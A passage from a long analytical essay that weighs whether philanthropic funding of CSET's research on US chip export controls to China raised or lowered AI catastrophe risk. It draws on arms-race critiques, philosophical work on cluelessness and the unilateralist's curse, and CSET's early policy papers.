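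Such a belief can lead to what Abiri's article calls a "Regulation Sacrifice", the idea that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than any safety that oversight could provide. Abiri finds this idea in Congress, the Trump administration and submissions from AI companies, including Anthropic, which urged the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment. He also sees a milder version in China, which dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI. He dates the idea's spread to 2022, the year of the first chip rule, but does not claim that one caused the other. The idea has also outlasted the strict version of the controls. Rendall and colleagues report that President Trump, who approved the H200 sales, still proclaims that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

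Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who share the researchers' concern about AI. In November 2024 a congressional commission called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024) that it did so on "threadbare evidence". In a forum discussion of the proposal, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024), Karthik Tadepalli called export controls "a declaration of hostility" and said they were enough to start an arms race. He reasoned that forcing the US and Chinese economies apart leaves each side with less to lose from a race and more to gain. He concluded that AI policy people who back the controls must find an arms race acceptable.

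Another commenter in that discussion did not go that far, but had thought at the time that the work on export controls was bad and likely to worsen the race. Effective altruists then celebrated the controls as a great success. That was one reason the commenter came to think the movement's future AI policy work would probably be "net harmful", though the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's main donors, mattered more. Leopold Aschenbrenner's widely read 2024 essay urged the United States to win the race, and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, attributed a "non-trivial fraction" of Aschenbrenner's influence to the movement and its ideas about AI safety.

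Other critics object to how the safety community talks. Zvi (2025), in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion*, wrote that a government which puts winning the race first should at least try to win it. The researcher Richard Ngo called this a surprisingly common mistake among people who work on AI safety, who he said adopt the goal of winning in order to argue about means and so strengthen the idea they set out to resist. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition* criticizes a safety group for writing about whole countries as if each were a single player. Podar, in *Heramb Podar's quick takes*, calls the controls a step in the right direction but thinks that too much policy research is meant to shape a narrative when it should inform. A list of personal policy suggestions on Open Philanthropy's own website deliberately omits chip controls, which its author thinks have "both pros and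 cons".

Supporters reply that the rivalry is older than the research. Abiri himself records that Xi told a Politburo meeting on 31 October 2018 that China must occupy the high ground in critical AI technologies. CSET opened the following January, and Washington was already restricting Chinese technology companies before CSET published its chip papers. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying behind the story of an AI race to the technology industry, which has its own reasons to promote it. Defenders of CSET add that some of its early work argued that Chinese AI was less advanced than Washington believed, which should have calmed officials.

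This reply is a good answer to the claim that the researchers invented the contest, but it is weaker against the claim that they intensified it, because a general rivalry need not have become a fight over compute. And if officials would have thought the same way without the research, the researchers lose most of the credit for any good the controls did, along with most of the blame.

### Influence as a cost

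On the critics' view, the more the research influenced the controls, the more harm it did, so the successes a funder would normally report are evidence of harm. Suppose the controls raised the risk of catastrophe by 10 basis points. If the research caused 5 per cent of that increase, it added half a basis point, or 400,000 deaths in expectation. If it caused 20 per cent, it added 2 basis points, or 1.6 million deaths. If nobody had read the papers, only the money spent on them would have been lost.

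The research could have changed how officials thought about AI as well as what they banned, so an estimate of its effect on risk has to include both. Suppose the controls lowered the risk by 4 basis points and the research deserves credit for a quarter of that reduction, or 1 basis point. Suppose also that officials' belief in an AI race raised the risk by 10 basis points and the research was responsible for 15 per cent of that increase, or 1.5 basis points. The research would then have raised the risk by half a basis point overall, even though the controls it recommended lowered it.

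## The case that the effect has no knowable sign

The Effective Altruism Forum post that questioned the controls' effects on war and on cooperation over other dangers appeared within days of the October 2022 rule. Its author also asked whether the controls would set Chinese AI back by years or decades, or eventually produce a powerful Chinese AI industry with no ties to the American one. The author could not tell whether the controls would make war more or less likely, and thought that if they made it more likely, their net effect on AI risk would also be unclear.

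The comments did not settle the question. One reader expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years but also to make the United States lose its influence over that AI, and could not say whether the benefit of the delay outweighed the harm of the lost influence. The reader thought the answer might depend on timing, because if dangerous AI is still far off, long-term influence matters more relative to a few years of delay.

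The forum author was asking for more work, which may clarify an unclear effect. Some philosophers make a much stronger claim, that for many decisions nobody has grounds for even a rough probability that the overall effect is good. They call this cluelessness. If it applies to the controls, the value of the research behind them can't be known either.

### Effects that cancel and effects that don't

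In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves separates a harmless version of the problem from a serious one. She starts with someone who helps an old woman across the road. The delay changes who each of them meets that day and eventually which children are born, and what those children do will matter far more than the help did.

These effects do not actually cancel out. If each one is a step of equal size in a random direction, up or down, the total tends to drift away from zero. On average it will be about 8 steps from zero after 100 steps, and about 80 after 10,000. So nobody can be much more than 50 per cent sure that helping the woman will turn out better than walking past.

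But decisions depend on expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, an equally plausible story has walking past lead to one. The two stories deserve the same probability, so they cancel exactly in expectation. Greaves calls such cases simple. The chip controls have countless effects of this kind. They changed the working days of thousands of people in California and Shanghai, and so changed who met whom. A child born as a result might start a war, but so might a child who would have been born without the rule.

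This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without limits. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf. If the possibilities are "red or not red", the principle gives red a probability of one half, but if they are "red, blue, green or yellow", it gives red a quarter. Greaves accepts this but thinks some restricted version must be right, since nobody could learn anything from a medical trial without one. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects her distinction between harmless and serious cases and concludes that the problem is worse than she believes.

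In the serious cases, which she calls complex, there are reasons to think that the unforeseeable effects of one option will tend to be substantially better, reasons to think the same of the other option, and no clear way to weigh them. Her main example is a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Saving children's lives changes the size of the population, but it is hard to say by how much, because parents who expect their children to survive may have fewer children. People also disagree about whether a larger population is good. The standard estimates of what the charity achieves leave out these population effects, which could outweigh the lives saved.

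Even the main effects of the chip controls are disputed, whereas the direct benefit of mosquito nets is well measured. Supporters argue from what developers could do with a longer lead, and critics from how Chinese leaders interpret American behaviour. Unlike the two stories about the dictator, these arguments are not symmetrical, so nothing justifies treating them as cancelling out. Inconclusive arguments do not make the probability 50 per cent either, because, as Greaves points out, no plausible principle demands equal probabilities in all such cases.

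### When no single probability fits the evidence

A person who is asked how likely it is that the controls lowered catastrophic risk might find 55 per cent no easier to defend than 45. One response is to use imprecise probabilities, which represent a person's beliefs by the set of all probabilities that the evidence allows. A set that runs from 40 to 60 per cent means that the evidence singles out no figure in that range, not that there is a correct one which more thought would find.

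In the earlier illustration, the research was worth 0.2 basis points to someone 60 per cent confident that the controls helped, and minus 0.2 to someone 40 per cent confident. Someone who accepts every probability from 40 to 60 per cent as reasonable therefore gets every value from minus 0.2 to 0.2 basis points.

Mogensen (2019) explains in *Maximal cluelessness* that, under the "maximality rule", a person should prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value on every probability in the set. Here, funding the research has the higher expected value at 60 per cent and not funding it has the higher expected value at 40 per cent, so the person should prefer neither.

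The two options are not equally good either. If they were, any small benefit added to one would make it better. Suppose the grant also brought a benefit worth 0.01 basis points. Its value would then range from minus 0.19 to 0.21 basis points. That range still includes both negative and positive values, so the funder would still have no reason to prefer either option.

Philosophers disagree about what someone in this position may do. Greaves considers three rules. On the most permissive, an option is acceptable unless some alternative is better under every probability in the set, so funding and not funding are both acceptable. On the strictest, an option is unacceptable if some alternative is better under any of them, so both are unacceptable. On the third, it is indeterminate whether either is acceptable, and Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable.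 Some rules do pick one option, such as the rule of choosing the one with the least bad worst case, but Mogensen thinks reason cannot require such pessimism.

Mogensen applies the maximality rule to a choice between the mosquito-net charity and one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. He concludes that someone who cares only about doing the most good need not prefer the nets, since a tiny change in the chance of human extinction could outweigh the lives they save. He doubts that work aimed directly at preventing extinction, such as raising awareness of the dangers of AI, avoids this problem, because there is little evidence that such work succeeds and its results take too long to observe.

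He also admits that he can't prove that a rational person's probabilities must be so widely spread. He relies on an intuition that he thinks most people share, and he is inclined to believe the usual effective altruist conclusions. This matters for the chip research because imprecise probabilities don't by themselves make the sign unknowable. If the evidence allowed any probability from 55 to 75 per cent in the same illustration, all of them would favour the research, leaving aside its cost. The sign is unknowable only if the range includes the point at which the answer changes. Whether it does depends on evidence about chips, China and AI developers, and can't be settled by philosophical argument alone.

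### Consequences that have not occurred to anyone

Anthony DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026), a forum post that sums up a longer series, gives a reason to expect very wide ranges. People are unaware of many possible consequences of their actions, or can describe them only very vaguely. They therefore can't list all the outcomes and weigh them, as they could under ordinary uncertainty, such as the roll of a die.

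The argument has three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another for the good of everyone, however distant, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of themselves, able to add up all the consequences, would rank it higher.
2. If a person's understanding of the consequences is too coarse, they have no such grounds.
3. People's understanding of the total consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

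If all three are true, concern for the good of everyone never favours one action over another. Other reasons, such as honesty and compassion, still apply.

In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that not knowing which way unknown effects point does not make them symmetrical, so we cannot assume they cancel like the two stories about the dictator. When people discover a new consequence, it should also change their view of what else they may have missed. Effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their earlier conclusions, and the possibilities that occur to people are not a random sample, since people tend to notice the ones that interest them. DiGiovanni sets out a form of expected value that allows for consequences people haven't thought of, and argues that it cannot rank one strategy above another.

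DiGiovanni's argument covers welfare across the whole cosmos, including what a civilisation does after it settles other planets. With the chip research, the question is only whether the controls made an AI catastrophe more likely. That question concerns a much shorter period and doesn't require working out how good each possible future would be. But the answer still depends on how governments, companies and AI systems will behave while AI far more capable than people is being built, and DiGiovanni thinks that is too new for anyone's intuitions about it to be reliable.

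### Russia in 2022 and an American developer in 2026

Work on the controls had consequences that a funder could hardly have foreseen in 2019. American officials were planning to use the foreign direct product rule against China when Russia massed troops on Ukraine's border at the end of 2021. According to The Wire China, a news outlet, that plan helped inform US policy towards Russia. Two people told its reporters that Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, asked at a Christmas party why the United States would not do to Russia what it planned to do to China. The United States announced sanctions that used the rule immediately after the invasion in February 2022, some eight months before the China controls appeared.

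The party story depends on those two unnamed people. The Trump administration had already used the same rule against Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, in 2020, so officials might well have thought of using it on Russia without any plan for China. Even if the plan was decisive, its effect on catastrophic risk is hard to determine. A shortage of chips may have weakened Russia's army and made other governments more reluctant to invade a neighbour. It may also have pushed Russia closer to China and left Washington with fewer threats to make in a later crisis between nuclear powers.

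Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers to order Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The stated concern was apparently cyber security. Anthropic, one of the companies that had argued hardest for export controls on chips, could not quickly tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Companies and government bodies in allied countries lost access without warning.

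The link to the research is looser here. The department's powers are much older than CSET, and chips and models are different things, though the unenforced Diffusion Rule covered both. Several years of treating AI as a matter for export licences plausibly made the order to Anthropic easier to imagine, but that is an inference, and a government worried about hacking could have issued the same order without that history.

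The effect of the order on risk could again go either way. It showed that a government can take a powerful model out of use within days, which would be valuable if a model turned out to be dangerous. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries which depend on American models now have a strong reason to build their own. Most can't afford to keep up with the leaders, but if a few tried, there would be more developers near the frontier. One of the main arguments for the chip controls was that they would keep that number down. Anthropic itself had also announced the abilities that reportedly prompted the order, after a preview model found serious security flaws in every major operating system and browser. Other developers may therefore conclude that it is safer to disclose less.

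The two cases support part of DiGiovanni's argument, because they show that a policy can have effects well beyond its purpose within a few years and that these effects don't come in pairs that cancel out. They are weaker evidence that the effects left out of an estimate outweigh those included. Neither case has clearly changed the chance of catastrophe by as much as a longer American lead or a fiercer race would, and people who know about the two cases can now include them in an estimate. Surprises make the sign unknowable only if they are large enough to reverse the balance of the known effects, and two striking examples can't show how often that happens.

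### The funder still has to choose

A funder either pays for the research or doesn't. In the illustration above, paying makes sense only if the probability is above 50 per cent, and refusing only if it is below. Critics of cluelessness therefore say that whoever decides is acting on a probability and might as well state it. Greaves describes a sceptic with a similar view, who thinks a rational person simply settles on a probability and then does whatever has the higher expected value. She allows that the sceptic may be right.

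DiGiovanni answers that having to choose does not give a funder a reason to pick either option. A funder who pays because a coin landed heads acts like someone who thinks the controls probably helped, but has learned nothing about the controls from the toss.

Two bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga raise a further problem for imprecise probabilities. Applied to the controls, the first bet pays $15 if they did not lower the risk and loses $10 if they did, and the second does the reverse. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But someone whose probabilities that the controls lowered the risk run from 30 to 70 per cent values each bet alone at anything from minus $2.50 to $7.50, so the maximality rule lets them turn down both, one after the other. A funder could make the same mistake by refusing two grants, one useful only if the controls helped and the other only if they did harm,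 even though the pair would do good in either case.

Mogensen accepts this as a real drawback of his rule. Anyone who wants to keep the rule and still call refusing both bets irrational has to judge a series of decisions as a whole, because each refusal is reasonable on its own. That is a good argument against assessing grants one at a time, but it doesn't help with a single grant whose sign is in doubt, because someone who takes both bets is guaranteed a profit without learning anything about the controls.

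Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, describes the predicament as one of fragile probabilities, which further research could change substantially. A person can be 50 per cent sure both that a coin will land heads and that the controls helped, but a month of reading would not change the first probability and might move the second to 30 or 70 per cent. On this account, the sensible response to the controls is to make a best guess, stay open to revising it, and do more research if the decision can wait. According to DiGiovanni, Lewis also argues that people's guesses need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni objects that forecasting the near future well is weak evidence that people can judge total consequences, where their intuitions may follow something other than the truth.

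Much of the dispute over the controls consists of ordinary forecasting questions, such as how many AI chips a Chinese factory will produce next year. People can check those forecasts against what happened and improve. But nobody has a record of predicting whether a country that leads in AI will use its lead carefully, because there are no past cases. A best guess about the controls therefore combines well-founded estimates with nearly arbitrary ones.

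Because a funder has to choose, refusing a grant is no more neutral than making one. But the probability behind that choice may still contain little information. If two funders with the same evidence start with probabilities of 45 and 55 per cent that the controls reduce AI risk, they will reach opposite decisions, and neither will have an argument that should change the other's mind.

### The same doubt applied to other policies

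If this kind of doubt is a reason to dismiss the chip research, it should count against other policy work too. Greaves says that a government deciding whether to go to war, or whether to raise taxes to pay for schools, also faces good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. So does a person choosing a degree course or considering giving up caffeine. Most people make such decisions without much distress, and she describes constant paralysis over them as close to an illness. She concludes that the worry about charitable giving is either overdone or really caused by something else.

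DiGiovanni argues that guesses deserve trust when people understand the mechanisms well and have a history of success with similar problems. A ministry that raises teachers' pay knows roughly how pay affects recruitment, and it can look at other places that have done the same and check the results within a few years. People have neither advantage when they guess at an action's total consequences across the cosmos. But this distinction supports only the ministry's guesses about schools. When asked how better schools affect the risk of extinction, the ministry is as clueless as the funder of chip research.

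The same doubt would also remove the case for much of what critics of the controls support. Dialogues with Chinese scientists might build trust, or they might spread dangerous techniques. Research that makes AI systems safer might also persuade companies to release them sooner. If nobody can know whether the controls raised or lowered the risk, nobody can say that the researchers did harm. A funder convinced by this argument might set aside every effect it cannot judge and pay for near-term benefits. DiGiovanni thinks this approach would arguably favour causes other than AI.

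*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* objects that the philosophers treat a difficult question as impossible to answer. The claim that nobody could form any reasonable expectation, however carefully they investigated, is itself very confident, which is at odds with the humility they urge. The objection is convincing for the parts of the chip dispute that evidence can inform, but weaker where the evidence will arrive only after the danger has passed or the catastrophe has happened.

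The philosophical debate remains open. In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum held a competition for the best criticism of cluelessness. It drew 76 essays and Elliott Thornley won first prize, but the judges withheld an additional prize of up to $50,000 (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). Two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni, whose own arguments were being criticized, so the judges' decision is weak evidence about whether the critics were right.

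The same doubt applies to every policy, so it is not an objection to the chip research in particular. A government that had ignored the chip papers would also have been gambling on how China and the AI companies would behave, with Nvidia's best chips still on sale in Shanghai. This does not make it any clearer whether the research raises or lowers AI risk, since a problem that affects every policy may still be a problem.

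## The case for judging the research by what was known and what it built

Someone who can't tell whether the controls raised or lowered AI risk may still have a view on the grants to CSET. One such view is that critics should judge the decision to fund the research by what the funder could have known between 2019 and 2021, and should also count everything the money built, including analysts, data and contacts that officials can use for policies unrelated to chips.

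### What the funder could have known

The value of a decision given what was known at the time can differ widely from its value in hindsight, as the physicist Joseph Rotblat's choice shows. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) recount in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that in 1939 Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an explosion of unprecedented power, and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. In hindsight he helped start a race against a weaker rival than he had feared, but his choice is much easier to defend given what he knew in 1939.

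In January 2019 nobody at Open Philanthropy could have known about the October 2022 rule. ChatGPT was nearly four years away and CSET had published nothing. Open Philanthropy expected government action to greatly affect the benefits and risks of AI, "depending on details that are difficult to ...". On that evidence, paying for a team of well-qualified analysts looks reasonable.

The defence that nobody could have foreseen the controls is much stronger for the first of the funder's three grants than for the last, because the funder could have known more each time. By the last grant, in August 2021, CSET was already arguing in print for controls. The funder had also written in 2019 that it would need to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left CSET, and he went to the White House in early 2021.

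For the first grant, the funder listed only the risks of premature regulation, advice that came too early to be useful, dependence on Matheny and the usual troubles of a new organisation. It left out the possibility that CSET's own advice would help officials pursue technological superiority, even though the funder already feared arms races. That danger was foreseeable in 2019, so judging the grant by what was known then doesn't excuse the omission.

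The standard helps decide whether to trust the funder with the next grant, but it doesn't settle what the research was worth. If the controls made catastrophe more likely, everyone lives with that extra risk, even if the grants looked sensible at the time.

### What the money built

Open Philanthropy said it was paying for good advice to policymakers over the long run. CSET's stated goals were to assess technology in other countries, to write reports and briefings with practical policy options, and to prepare staff and students for important policy jobs. None of these goals mentions export controls.

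By the end of 2023 the centre had grown from two employees to more than 60 and had published over 250 reports, according to its annual report, *CSET at Five* (CSET, 2023). It had also translated 510 foreign documents, most of them Chinese, and made 192 of the translations public, including China's 14th Five-Year Plan and Russia's national AI strategy. An official planning sanctions and a diplomat preparing for talks with Beijing can use the same translation.

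Some of CSET's work weakens the case for chip controls. It surveyed more than 400 AI researchers and concluded that the main resource in AI is people, not compute. In July 2022, three months before the first rule, it warned that earlier American attempts to cut ties in the satellite industry without allies had harmed the country's competitiveness, according to its letter to supporters for that year. It later studied how well the chip controls worked, and CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists an analysis of Huawei's AI chips and the limits of the controls among the centre's four most widely read pieces. CSET also funded OpenMined, a nonprofit that ran an exercise letting the UK government test Anthropic's technology without exposing the company's secrets. A group that existed only to promote export controls would have had little reason to do any of this.

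### What CSET counts as success

CSET reported more than 600 "engagements with decision-makers" for 2023. It also listed more than 300 briefings, more than 300 media interviews or quotations and eight testimonies. These add up to just over 600, so about half of the engagements appear to have been with journalists.

For 2022 it listed changes in law and policy, including new visa rules that matched its recommendations; the CHIPS and Science Act, which funds US chip production; and a ban on sales of certain telecoms equipment in which the regulator cited a CSET report. It also listed four researchers who had begun one-year fellowships in government. For 2024 it reported hundreds of briefings, over 80 pieces of analysis and citations in prominent publications. In CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the new director calls the centre's early paper on AI chips "seminal".

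These figures would be the same if the controls had made catastrophe more likely, because the briefings would still have taken place and officials would still have cited the reports. CSET says its work informed several administrations' thinking on how to limit China's access to chipmaking tools, and it presents this as an achievement in itself. Its studies of the controls come closest to a check on its own advice, because they could show that the controls were failing to slow China. But controls that slowed China as intended would count as a success in those studies, even though they could still intensify a race.

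Like other organisations, CSET writes annual reports partly to attract donors. Its funder, Open Philanthropy, is better placed to look for harm, but as of 2025 its page for the 2019 grant contained no later assessment of the controls or of CSET's part in them.

A later grant suggests that Open Philanthropy still favoured the controls. In March 2025 it recommended $240,597 for the Institute for Security and Technology to study why compliance with the chip controls fails and to "develop and build support for" proposals to enforce them better, according to *Institute for Security and Technology — AI Chip Export Control Initiative*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants. A funder that believed the controls raised the risk of catastrophe would be unlikely to pay for better enforcement. The grant doesn't show how carefully Open Philanthropy had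 considered the case against the controls. It also makes it harder to describe the funder's whole programme as neutral capacity, because building support for stricter enforcement means taking a side.

### Large successes and large harms

Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, explained its "hits-based" approach three years before the first CSET grant. *Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky 2016) compares two $1 million grants. One is certain to prevent 500 deaths. The other has a 90 per cent chance of achieving nothing and a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considers them equally promising.

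He concludes that a funder should not insist on strong evidence, expert agreement or a high probability of success, because the greatest philanthropic successes often had none of these at the start. His examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research on the contraceptive pill.

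A funder with this approach can accept that CSET might have achieved nothing. But in Karnofsky's example, the worst outcome is that a grant achieves nothing. Suppose a third grant has an 85 per cent chance of achieving nothing, a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 deaths and a 5 per cent chance of causing 12,000. It is as likely to be a hit as the second grant, so a funder that looked only at its hits couldn't tell the two apart. But in expectation the third grant prevents 500 deaths and causes 600, a net loss of 100 lives.

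Karnofsky recommends asking how much damage a project could do if it were misguided, and using the answer to decide how hard to look for counterarguments. He also notes that his historical examples show how large an impact was, not whether it was good. One of them is the conservative legal movement in the United States, which people judge very differently depending on their politics.

Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) develop this into a general objection in *Counterproductive Altruism*. Effective altruists often argue that the best projects do many times more good than typical ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea think the evidence for this also supports the claim that some projects do many times more harm than typical failures.

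They argue that a project's effect is usually the product of many separate factors, and that such products vary enormously in size. This alone can't make a project harmful if all the factors are positive, but one factor in the chip research, the controls' effect on risk, may be negative. They also argue that a project may displace a better one. If CSET had not existed, somebody else might have founded a more cautious centre, or equally a more hawkish one.

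A class of projects can therefore do harm overall even if almost every project in it does good. If nine policy centres each cut the risk of catastrophe by 1 basis point and the tenth centre raises it by 20, the ten together raise it by 11. A funder can't rule this out by pointing to its best grant or to how many of its grants succeeded. But the argument only shows that very harmful grants are possible, and gives no reason to think CSET's grant was one of them.

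### One willing funder is enough

Bostrom and his co-authors describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which funders who all want to do good can still support too many bad projects. When any of several funders can pay for a project alone, and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value, the project goes ahead if even one thinks it worthwhile. The decision therefore falls to the most optimistic funder, who has probably overestimated the project's value.

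Suppose the project's true value is −1, and each funder's estimate has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A funder will think the project worthwhile only if its error is greater than +1, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. With *N* independent funders, the probability that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84^*N*.

| Funders who could pay | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
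|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 2 | 29% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |

Sharing evidence would help. Funders who can't share it should be more cautious the more of them there are. If the true values of projects are centred on zero and vary as much as the errors in funders' estimates, a single funder could act on any estimate above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two funders should then act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. Under their "principle of conformity", people in this position should act alone less often, by enough to cancel the curse.

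CSET's donor list shows no donor above $6 million apart from Open Philanthropy, which suggests that one funder's judgement was enough to create the centre. But the unilateralist's curse is a reason for doubt only if other funders were able to pay for such a centre and judged that it would do harm. Funders who never thought of the idea provide no evidence against it.

CSET also couldn't impose export controls itself and had to persuade officials. That would normally protect against one funder's mistake, but officials could support the controls for their stated aims without considering whether the controls made an AI catastrophe more likely.

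*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history doesn't clearly support the principle, and quotes Bostrom and colleagues conceding the point. Some good projects go ahead only because one person ignores everyone else's doubts.

### Paying for influence after the fact

A funder that can't predict which projects will succeed might instead wait and reward the ones that do. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Markets* describes the simplest version, in which a funder announces that it may later give money to people who have done something good. In more elaborate versions, a project sells certificates to investors, who provide money at the start and hope that a charitable funder will buy the certificates once the project succeeds.

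*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022), a forum post by Ofer and Owen Cotton-Barratt, explains that if a project does terrible harm, its certificates are worth nothing, the same as if it had made no difference. Suppose a project has a 10 per cent chance of turning out well, in which case a funder will pay $1 million for the certificates, and a 90 per cent chance of doing serious harm. The certificates are worth $100,000 in expectation, so investors will pay for the project even if they all think it should not happen.

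One remedy is for funders to reward only projects that were a good idea given what was known at the time. The post argues that this probably wouldn't be enough, because people tend to overestimate how good a gamble looked beforehand once it has paid off. The price also depends on whichever future funder will pay the most, so one careless funder can undo the caution of the rest.

Readers of the post suggested requiring projects to put down a deposit they would lose if they caused harm, or to buy insurance against it. These ideas might work for moderate harms, but no deposit could cover a catastrophe, and an insurer might not survive to pay. Denis Drescher, who ran an impact market with two colleagues, replied that prizes already create similar incentives without routinely causing disasters. He added that his team could remove any project or shut down the market.

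Policy careers can reward people in much the same way as selling certificates, though CSET sold none. A researcher whose proposal becomes law gains a reputation, better job offers and easier access to grants. If the law turns out years later to have raised the risk of catastrophe, the researcher will probably keep all three. Researchers therefore have an incentive to recommend bold action, even when the better advice is to wait. Awarding the chip research a prize because China had fallen behind would strengthen this incentive, unless the judges could also penalise researchers for harm.

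### Capacity is worth what people do with it

The main objection to counting CSET's staff, data and contacts as a benefit is that their value depends on how they are used. An analyst who can trace a supply chain can help design inspections for an arms treaty or find the best place to cut off a rival. Valuing this capacity means estimating how much it contributed to each later policy and whether that policy raised or lowered risk, which repeats the problem of judging the export controls for every policy.

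Critics of an AI race would dislike plenty of CSET's later work. In 2024 it studied how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps had adopted AI, and reported that people in the Pentagon and Congress embraced the lessons enthusiastically. In 2025 it used thousands of Chinese procurement documents to show how China's military was buying AI. If fear of China drives the race, such studies may intensify the race. That year CSET also held a workshop on AI systems that automate AI research, which is among the developments that most worry people who fear losing control of AI.

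A funder could reply that spreading its money over many policies makes the bet safer, but this doesn't improve the expected effect per policy. Suppose the capacity serves five policies of equal size, each with a 60 per cent chance of reducing risk. If the outcomes are independent, there is a 68 per cent probability that most of the five help. They are unlikely to be independent, though, because someone who is wrong about the benefits of an American lead will probably make the same mistake about several policies.

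A better reply is that well-informed officials choose better policies. Suppose a proposal is equally likely to lower or raise the risk of catastrophe by 4 basis points. If officials can't tell which it will do and adopt it half the time, the expected effect is zero. If good analysis leads them to adopt it 60 per cent of the time when it would help and 40 per cent when it would harm, they cut the risk by 0.4 basis points in expectation (0.5 × 0.6 × 4 minus 0.5 × 0.4 × 4). The analysis is valuable even if its funder doesn't know which policies are good. But if analysts only make proposals easier to carry out, and officials adopt helpful and harmful ones alike 70 per cent of the time, the expected effect is still zero.

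This reply works only if officials are trying to reduce the risk of catastrophe. Better information helps people achieve the aims they already have, and Open Philanthropy made the 2019 grant partly hoping to change officials' aims. CSET's annual figures show how often its staff briefed officials, but not whether any official's priorities changed as a result.

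## How much of the policy the research caused

Several of CSET's researchers later worked on the October 2022 rule as officials, so the link between the papers and the policy is unusually direct. That doesn't show how much of the rule would have been missing if nobody had funded the papers. The first Trump administration had already built much of the legal framework. The rule also stopped sales of the best AI chips to China, a step the papers had advised against.

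### What the papers recommended

CSET advised the Commerce Department on export controls in the month CSET opened. The department had asked for comments on controlling emerging technologies, and Matheny (2019) replied with a letter comparing possible targets. He considered software a poor target because it is easy to copy and hard to define legally. He favoured chipmaking tools because they are huge, fragile and expensive, and nearly all of them came from companies in the United States (47 per cent of the market), Japan (30 per cent) and the Netherlands (17 per cent). He did not consider AI chips a desirable target at that time, because China would respond by making its own.

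His evidence was the Sunway TaihuLight, a Chinese supercomputer. When export controls stopped Intel from supplying its processors, the builders used Chinese-designed ones instead, and the machine was the fastest in the world for two years. Intel lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales, and the Chinese chip industry gained the money and the experience.

A year later, in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, Flynn (2020) kept this ranking and added that controls on AI chips could work, but only after strict controls on chipmaking tools. Otherwise, he argued, if China were cut off from imported chips, it would build its own factories and equip them with imported tools. Flynn noted that the TaihuLight's processors might have been made with such tools. In the meantime, he accepted narrow limits on particular users and uses of chips.

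Khan and Flynn (2020) turned the idea into a plan in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*. They proposed that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refuse to sell China any lithography machine that can print transistors of 45 nanometres or smaller, a size the industry had reached in 2007. Machines already in China would gradually wear out because the suppliers' engineers could no longer repair them. They calculated that Chinese companies' share of the world's chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 per cent, or from 3 to 0.2 per cent if capacity is counted in transistors, which gives more weight to advanced chips.

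*Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* aimed to keep China buying advanced chips from democracies for peaceful commercial use, while letting the sellers refuse to supply its army and surveillance agencies. According to a footnote, controls on the chips themselves "may be inadvisable" until controls on chipmaking tools had limited China's factories. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* also aimed to keep China dependent on imports of advanced chips.

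Buchanan (2020), in *The AI triad and what it means for national security strategy*, gave a reason to care about chips by describing modern AI as computing power running algorithms that learn from data. According to a commentary on CSET's website, policymakers paid enormous attention to data and algorithms but treated computing power as a boring commodity. The triad explains why an official who accepted it might see a shipment of graphics chips as a matter of national security, though it doesn't imply any particular export control.

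The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) also recommended tool controls in its final report of March 2021. NSCAI's *Blueprint for Action* (2021) recommends that the same three countries adopt a presumption of denial for extreme ultraviolet machines and for the most capable older machines, which use immersion lithography. NSCAI's *Technology Protection*, a summary of the same chapter, adds that controls should slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries, as well as keep sensitive goods from them. But the commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips would substantially damage American chip companies. For the most powerful AI chips, it wanted sellers to certify that the buyer would not use them for human rights abuses, and to report their sales to China every quarter. It proposed identifying these chips by a performance threshold, much as the 2022 rule later identified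 the chips it banned.

| | Chipmaking tools | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
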